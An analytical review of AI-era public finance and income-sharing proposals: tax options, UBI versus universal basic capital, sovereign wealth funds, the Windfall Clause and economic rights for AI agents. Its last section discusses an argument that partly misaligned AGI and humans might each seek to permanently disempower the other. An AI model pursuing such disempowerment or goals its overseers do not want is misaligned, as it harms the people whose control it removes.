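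Dynan and colleagues' estimates for the US support the same conclusion. They start from official projections in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% three decades later. In their most disruptive scenario, GDP is about 35% higher than without AI, and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of households. Debt is 49 percentage points lower than projected. If the richest fifth received the extra income as a mix of wages and capital income, debt would be 94 points lower than projected. The two results differ because the researchers assume a tax rate of 15% on the new capital income, compared with 25.9% on the mix.

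Even these improvements may be partly illusory. In the mildest scenario, debt is 39 points lower, but 30 of those points come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. In the past, Congress has let much of that spending grow as fast as the economy.

The estimates also leave out the revenue lost when existing wages turn into capital income, because they apply the lower tax rate only to new income. Dynan and colleagues think this loss might be small if the displaced workers are mostly low-paid. But it matters for Cheng's argument, in which AI displaces office workers first, and many of them pay much more tax.

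### Comparing the tax options

| Tax | What it taxes | How people or companies could avoid it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption tax | Spending | Save the money or spend it abroad | People still do most of the consuming |
| Higher global minimum corporate tax | Profits of the largest multinationals | Split up the company, shift profits or win an exemption | Major countries cooperate |
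| Token tax | AI output sold to users | Run AI on their own computers or buy it from abroad | Much of AI's value shows up in token sales |
| Robot tax | Machines that replace workers | Reclassify machines or move production abroad | Officials can tell replacement from assistance |

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect consumption taxes to become a main source of revenue as AI displaces labor. These taxes apply to spending whether the money came from wages or capital. In the illustration above, a 4% tax on 75 of spending would recover the missing 3. Poorer households spend more of their income, so they would pay a larger share of it in tax unless the government exempted moderate amounts of spending. Wealthy owners could postpone the tax for decades by reinvesting, while their fortunes and influence grew.

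Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage in which autonomous AGI systems themselves use a growing share of the economy's resources, so taxing human spending might raise too little. They treat a tax on these systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many trees to cut from a growing forest. A heavier tax gives people more now but leaves less to grow, so the best rate depends on how much people value the present over the future.

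The Windfall Trust's proposal for corporate taxes builds on BEPS 2.0, a two-part OECD agreement. The first part, Pillar One, would let countries tax part of a multinational's profits according to where its customers are. Suppose a company earns $40 billion on $100 billion of revenue. Its profits above 10% of revenue are $30 billion, and a quarter of that, $7.5 billion, would be divided among the countries where it sells. A country with 10% of the sales could tax $750 million of the profit. The trust suggests gradually raising the share from a quarter to as much as half, at which point that country could tax $1.5 billion.

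Pillar Two sets a minimum tax rate of 15% for multinationals with at least €750 million in annual revenue. The trust proposal suggests raising the rate to perhaps 25%, which it roughly estimates would bring in at least $400 billion more a year. But the US withdrew its support in January 2025, and a deal a year later exempted American multinationals from the minimum, including many of the AI companies that the proposal targets. The proposal acknowledges this political obstacle and presents the plan as a long-term strategy that a crisis might make possible.

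A token tax would fall on the small units of text or other data that AI systems produce for users. Anthropic thinks such taxes deserve serious study even though they would reduce its revenue. But if competition makes AI nearly free, as in Cheng's scenario, a percentage tax on token sales will raise little, because most of the profit will go to the transport or health care companies that use AI. A fixed charge per token would raise more but would discourage cheap, useful applications.

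Robot taxes have the most critics. One is a fellow who worked on *Funding Government in the Age of AI*, a fellowship report supervised by Convergence Analysis. Summarizing the team's findings in a comment on an article in Transformer, an AI publication, the fellow ranked robot taxes "among the worst possible policies in most scenarios" because officials would struggle to define a robot or to show that automation had caused a layoff. The fellow considered BEPS 2.0 promising but noted that the United States had withdrawn from it.

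Tax Foundation describes Senator Bernie Sanders's robot tax proposals, which would end full deductions for equipment investment and add excise taxes on automating technology. Sanders cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argues that current tax rules favor automation. The tax rates support his argument. Dynan and colleagues cite official estimates that new equipment will face a tax rate of about 6%, while payroll taxes add roughly 15% to the cost of employing someone.

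The fellow's objections are strong against the excise tax but weak against limiting deductions, because a limit could apply to all equipment, so nobody would have to define a robot. But it would also make hospital scanners and factory tools more expensive. Cutting payroll taxes would narrow the gap by lowering taxes on labor instead, but it would weaken the link between contributions and benefits that protects Social Security politically.

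Governments could also raise existing taxes on capital. In the illustration, raising the rate from 15% to 20% restores all the lost revenue even without growth. Dynan and colleagues mention proposals to raise corporate and top income tax rates, and to end a rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains made before they inherited. Higher rates would discourage some investment and push some of it abroad. But this approach does not require a definition of AI or a global treaty, so it is a better first step than a token or robot tax.

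### What to start before the outcome is clear

At the July 2026 workshop run by Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust, 46 participants, about a third of them from industry, looked for policies that would suit two scenarios for 2030. In the "Slow" scenario, disruption is gradual, and workers have unstable earnings and fewer hours than they want. In the "Fast" scenario, jobs disappear faster than new ones appear.

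Participants voted on the proposals they found most promising. In the American discussions, these included:

- higher capital gains and corporate taxes, without agreement on a single method
- wider collective bargaining
- broader and more generous unemployment insurance
- much more training through community colleges and apprenticeships
- public services that don't depend on having a job, built by expanding existing programs

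Participants in the global discussions favored open-source AI models trained on local data, worker protections in public procurement, a say for workers in how employers use AI, and better data on AI's effects on jobs.

The votes leave open whether every proposal suits both futures. American participants generally wanted more training in either future, but global participants were more likely to see it as a policy for the Slow one. Many participants also worried that the proposals were too small for the Fast future.

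Some groups wanted triggers that would automatically expand support when conditions worsened. Others replied that governments have historically built such policies only after a crisis. Dynan and colleagues suggest that persistently high unemployment could trigger worker assistance, and that a high capital share of income could trigger public purchases of company shares. An unemployment trigger could easily fail to activate in the Slow future, because people with too few hours or a worse job still count as employed. Governments would also need to track hours, earnings and the hiring of young workers in exposed occupations.

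## Sharing ownership, income and public services

Wage insurance and retraining help people get back to work, but if decent jobs became permanently scarce, people would need income from another source. Governments could tax income or wealth and pay out the revenue as cash or services (redistribution). They could also spread the ownership of assets so that people receive capital income directly (predistribution). Cheng used to favor a form of redistribution and now puts more weight on ownership.

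### From cash payments to shared ownership

Cheng set out his earlier view in a personal essay, *What you really mean when you claim to support “UBI for job automation”* (2024). Paying $12,000 a year to 330 million Americans would cost $3.96 trillion. Cheng called this a 40% increase in a federal budget of $6.1 trillion, but the increase would be 65%.

Cheng preferred a negative income tax, which pays people whose income is below a threshold and shrinks the payment as they earn more. He roughly estimated that it would cost $650 billion a year, a sixth of the cost of UBI, assuming that a third of Americans would qualify and receive $6,000 on average.

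Most of that saving depends on people earning wages. If two thirds of Americans qualified, the same method would put the cost at $1.3 trillion, and if nobody earned anything, the program would cost as much as UBI. A negative income tax therefore suits an economy where most people still work, but would not be a cheap response to AGI.

In their 2026 roadmap, Cheng and Schaal look beyond cash, arguing that UBI needs "perpetual political will", whereas owning capital gives people durable property rights. Knight reports in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (2026) that OpenAI's Sam Altman likewise no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough and wants citizens to own a stake in AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei still names UBI as an option, funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains.

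The main designs differ in who holds the assets and who can stop the payments. Universal basic capital (UBC) gives everyone income-producing assets. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, which here would hold shares in AI companies. Universal basic services are free public services that don't depend on having a job. Under the Windfall Clause, a company promises in advance to share extreme profits.

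| Design | Who owns the assets | Who decides on payments | What people get | How it could be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBI | Private owners, whom the government taxes | The legislature | Regular cash | The legislature cuts the payment or lets inflation erode it |
| Universal basic services | The government or providers it pays | The legislature and public agencies | Health care, education, perhaps housing and food | Budget cuts, fees or stricter eligibility |
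| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | The government, within the fund's rules | Cash dividends or public services | The government cuts dividends or spends the fund |
| UBC | Individuals | Company boards set dividends | Shares, dividends and perhaps votes | Owners sell, or the government taxes or seizes the shares |
| Windfall Clause | The company's shareholders | The company sets terms in advance, and a fund or charity distributes the money | Cash or programs | The company hides profits or never reaches the threshold |

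*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), an article for the research group Epoch AI, ranks such proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital. Under UBI, citizens influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate those companies. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder, and it keeps receiving dividends even if a company moves abroad. UBC gives the votes and dividends to individuals directly. To give citizens the most control, Trammell and Ho imagine "kill switches" that let them shut down some of the machines they own, much as workers can withhold their labor in a strike.

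The ranking can have exceptions. A democratic fund that votes a large block of shares could give citizens more influence than UBC, whose millions of small shareholders may never coordinate.

Trammell and Ho also give three reasons for governments not to just hand out cash and let people buy shares themselves. People might save too little, and a large fund can invest more cheaply than individuals can. The third reason bears most directly on Cheng's worry about concentrated wealth: someone who spends a whole UBI payment leaves more of the economy in the hands of a few owners, which has political consequences for everyone else.

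Politicians have begun to discuss public stakes in AI companies, but the amounts per person are small. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes talks about a 5% share of the company. At the $850 billion valuation given in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026), that share is worth about $129 per American, which would pay about $6 a year if invested at a 5% return. Even the 50% stake that Senator Sanders wants would pay only about $64 a year. A useful fund would have to own much more than one AI company. The government would also be regulating a company whose profits it shared.

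### How long capital takes to grow

Cheng and Schaal want governments to experiment with UBC now because spreading ownership could take decades. Suppose the goal is to pay each person $12,000 a year forever, and investments earn 5% a year after inflation. Each person would need $240,000 of capital (12,000 ÷ 0.05). A $50,000 grant would take about 32 years to grow that large, assuming no withdrawals, taxes or fees.

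| Years of growth | Value of the account | Yearly income at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $2,500 |
| 4 | $60,800 | $3,000 |
| 10 | $81,400 | $4,100 |
| 20 | $132,700 | $6,600 |
| 32 | $238,200 | $11,900 |

This supports starting early, but it also shows that an early start would help little if displacement came soon. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario unfolds in less than four years. By then the account would pay a quarter of the target, and topping everyone up to $12,000 would cost the government nearly $3 trillion a year.

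AI could speed this up by raising returns. At a 10% return, $120,000 would be enough, and the grant would grow to that amount in just over nine years. But ordinary investors might not earn 10%, because share prices may already reflect AI's expected profits.

The roadmap's claim that spreading ownership would take decades comes from *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), which was discussing grants to recent and future birth cohorts. Cheng and Schaal stretch the claim to "even in the most ambitious cases", but a government could spread ownership at once by transferring existing shares to every adult. The obstacle is cost, since $50,000 for every American is $16.5 trillion, or about four years of UBI. Grants to newborns are far cheaper, but a 50-year-old accountant who loses a job would get nothing from them.

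The case for starting early applies equally to a sovereign wealth fund, which would have an advantage over individual accounts if displacement came soon. After four years, $16.5 trillion would grow to about $20 trillion and could pay out $1 trillion a year. Individual accounts would split this into $3,000 a year for everyone, while a fund could pay $12,000 a year each to more than 80 million people who had lost their income.

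The policy framework Anthropic (2026) published in June also starts with capital accounts. Its first tier applies at about 5% unemployment. The accounts would go first to children, young adults and workers in exposed occupations, and could hold shares in AI companies. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts would grow too slowly to offset permanent job losses that happen soon. The framework would also let people withdraw money for retraining or relocation, which would slow the accounts' growth further. In the example above, withdrawing $20,000 after ten years would delay reaching the $240,000 target by almost six years.

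In the second tier, at about 10% unemployment, Anthropic would add monthly payments for people who have exhausted their unemployment benefits. It would also support rules that slow displacement, if they applied to every firm. UBI and AI wealth funds don't appear until the third tier, where Anthropic lists them only as candidates for research.

The third tier begins only when unemployment exceeds historical peaks. Even the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario would not reach it, because overall unemployment rises to 11.9%, which is lower than the American rate in April 2020. Anthropic also advises governments to watch the labor share, wages and participation, but unemployment remains the primary trigger. The Windfall Trust suggests in its newsletter that hiring and labor force participation might be better measures, because many people would leave the workforce or never enter it.

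The newsletter also noted that Anthropic had not promised to share its own equity with the public, a step that would help show whether the framework is a credible commitment.

### Whether someone would pay anyway

Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher, questioned the need for such plans in a comment on Cheng's launch essay. If humanity stays in control and becomes vastly richer, he argued, ending poverty would take perhaps 0.0001% of its resources. He expected someone to pay for it, since one willing donor would be enough even if the rich were not generous in general.

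The argument works best at a level of wealth that is very far off. Paying $12,000 a year to 8 billion people would cost $96 trillion, most of what the world now produces. The world economy would have to be roughly 800,000 times larger for that to be 0.0001% of output. That would take about 95 years at 15.4% annual growth, the rate in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. A lower income floor would become affordable much sooner, but many people could be poor for decades before the cost of one became trivial.

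Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, models how productive AI would have to become for its profits to finance a UBI without additional taxes. Even then, somebody would have to be willing to direct the profits to it. Autor and Thompson doubt that abundance makes people generous, and point out that slavery long outlasted the invention of the power loom. Trammell and Ho call relying on donors the "philanthropic equilibrium". It gives citizens no control over capital, and a shock or a new bargain among the wealthy could end the arrangement.

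A related worry is that people who lose economic leverage will lose political leverage too. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays separate from the project, though Cheng reviewed part of it, compares AGI to oil. Governments that rely on oil revenue have less reason to invest in their citizens, because they don't depend on taxing people's work. AGI could put governments and companies everywhere in that position. The series therefore recommends building AI that keeps people economically useful, giving ordinary people control over it, and strengthening democratic institutions.

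Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country makes large transfers to elderly and disabled people, whose labor employers don't value much. This is good evidence that people can keep benefits without working. But retirees vote alongside workers who expect to retire themselves, and most of them paid into the system, so their pensions are weak evidence about a country where hardly anyone's labor matters.

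Norway is a better counterexample to a strict version of the resource curse, since it has a lot of oil and a generous welfare state. But it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. That is a reason to set up funds and services while voters still have leverage.

Even a reliable donor would leave some problems unsolved. Autor and Thompson note that beachfront property, exclusive experiences and social status would remain scarce, so people living on a fixed payment could be comfortable but have no chance of getting them. They also ask readers to imagine Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg making all major decisions about resources. Citizens might live well, but they would have little say in how their society developed.

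### Whether ownership lasts longer than benefits

Cheng and Schaal's case for ownership over UBI depends on property rights being harder to take away than a UBI. Yelizarova's anthology essay contrasts Alaska, which usually pays each resident $1,000 to $2,000 a year from its oil fund, with the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, which pays members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenues. Alaska can reduce its payments in a budget crisis, while tribal law protects the Cherokee payments. Both are collective funds, so the difference in security comes from the strength of the legal claim, not from individual ownership.

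Individuals can also lose property by selling it. After the fall of the Soviet Union, Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and did not understand the vouchers, so they sold them cheaply to brokers, and a few oligarchs ended up with much of the wealth. A similar program worked better in Czechoslovakia, and Yelizarova credits public education and a more stable economy. Autor and Thompson would give new owners governance rights and restrict them from selling to wealthy buyers. Limits on sales would prevent a repeat of Russia's experience, but people would have less freedom to use what they own.

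Britain's Child Trust Fund shows that ownership can protect people who already have assets, but that a program giving out assets can be as easy to cancel as a cash benefit. The government opened investment accounts for children from 2003 and closed the program to newborns in 2011. The 6.3 million existing accounts survived and were worth £10.5 billion by April 2021, but children born later got nothing.

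Public services can also last, and Cheng and Schaal cite Britain's National Health Service, Finland's free universities and Vienna's social housing as examples. If the intelligence curse argument is right, a government that no longer needed its citizens could tax away their dividends as easily as it could cut UBI. Property is somewhat safer than cash benefits for current owners, but both depend on the same courts and legislatures.

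### The Windfall Clause and sharing across borders

Under the Windfall Clause, a company would sign a contract to donate part of its profits above a threshold, before anyone knows which company will earn that much. The threshold could be 1% of world GDP, which is now more than $1 trillion a year. One commenter on *The Windfall Clause*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that the rate in the original report's example tops out at 50%. At that rate, a company with profits $200 billion above the threshold would owe at most $100 billion, or $12.50 for each person in the world.

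Cullen O'Keefe, who did the original legal research on the windfall clause, argues in the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* that corporate law allows such contracts. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Mueller and Harack, 2021) models companies racing to build transformative AI. In the model, companies often benefited from joining the agreement and rarely wanted to withdraw, even after learning each other's capabilities. But a company could stay in the agreement and still hide its profits.

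In its launch essay, the project promised a revision that would account for geopolitical tensions and for advanced AI becoming a cheap commodity. Cheap AI is a serious problem for the clause because AI developers might never reach the threshold if most of the profit goes to companies that use AI, as in Cheng's scenario.

The project does not appear to have published a separate revision, but Yelizarova's essay addresses much of this. It considers taking equity in companies early, charging large firms for access to advanced AI if they automate much of their workforce, and sending some national tax revenue to an international fund. Yelizarova acknowledges that buying equity requires knowing which companies will profit, and that access charges require AI providers to cooperate. A provider that refused to charge could win its rivals' customers.

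International sharing matters because a national fund would pay only its own country's citizens. Yelizarova cites a PwC estimate that AI could add $15.7 trillion to world GDP by 2030, with only $1.7 trillion going to the Global South outside China. The proposed global dividend would start with the poorest communities. Paying $1 a day to the poorest billion people would cost $365 billion a year. At a 5% return, funding this would take $7.3 trillion of capital, more than eight times OpenAI's $850 billion valuation.

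In 2024, Cheng considered global redistribution politically unrealistic and didn't count on voluntary donations from AI companies. Yelizarova hopes a crisis will change what is possible, as the Depression and World War II did before 44 countries met at Bretton Woods to redesign the world's financial system. But those governments expected to benefit from stable trade, while a country that owned most of the world's AI might need much less from the others.

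### Economic rights for AI agents

The project also promised an essay on limited economic rights for AI agents, and its anthology now includes Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*. The essay proposes letting AGI systems own property, make contracts and seek legal remedies when someone harms them. It justifies these rights by their benefits to people and doesn't rely on AI having moral status.

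The essay assumes that AGI systems will be partly misaligned, meaning they will sometimes pursue goals people don't want. If their owners kept everything they produced, such systems would have little reason to work hard or innovate. Owners would also keep the systems from doing more valuable work elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, would be unlikely to let its best models do research for Anthropic. As evidence that free labor is more productive, the essay cites research finding that abolishing serfdom in Russia raised industrial output by 39% to 86%.

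AI agents would keep some of the wealth, but the essay argues that faster growth would eventually make up for it. If the agents consumed half of all output, people would break even once the economy was twice as large as it would have been without AI rights. How long that takes depends on how much rights would raise growth, which the essay doesn't estimate. If they raised it from 4% to 5% a year, it would take about 72 years, and if they raised it from 5% to 10%, about 15 years.

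Evidence from serfdom may not apply to AI. Serfs had their own needs before anyone forced them to work, whereas developers can try to train AI systems to work well without pay. The better they succeed, the weaker the case for paying AI. Ordinary people would also need a share of the human half, so the essay relies on taxing and redistributing large fortunes, whether people or AI systems own them. Governments would then have to tax a new and possibly very powerful group of owners.

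Salib and Goldstein (2026) defend similar rights on safety grounds in the *Virginia Law Review*. Salib is a listed contributor to the project. They argue that without such rights, people and AI systems would each do best by permanently disempowering the other, even though the conflict would be damaging. The right to trade and own property would give both sides something to lose. This would work only if AI systems kept gaining from trade with people. If human labor lost most of its value, as Cheng expects, people would mainly have land, computing hardware and other property to offer, and those without property would have very little.
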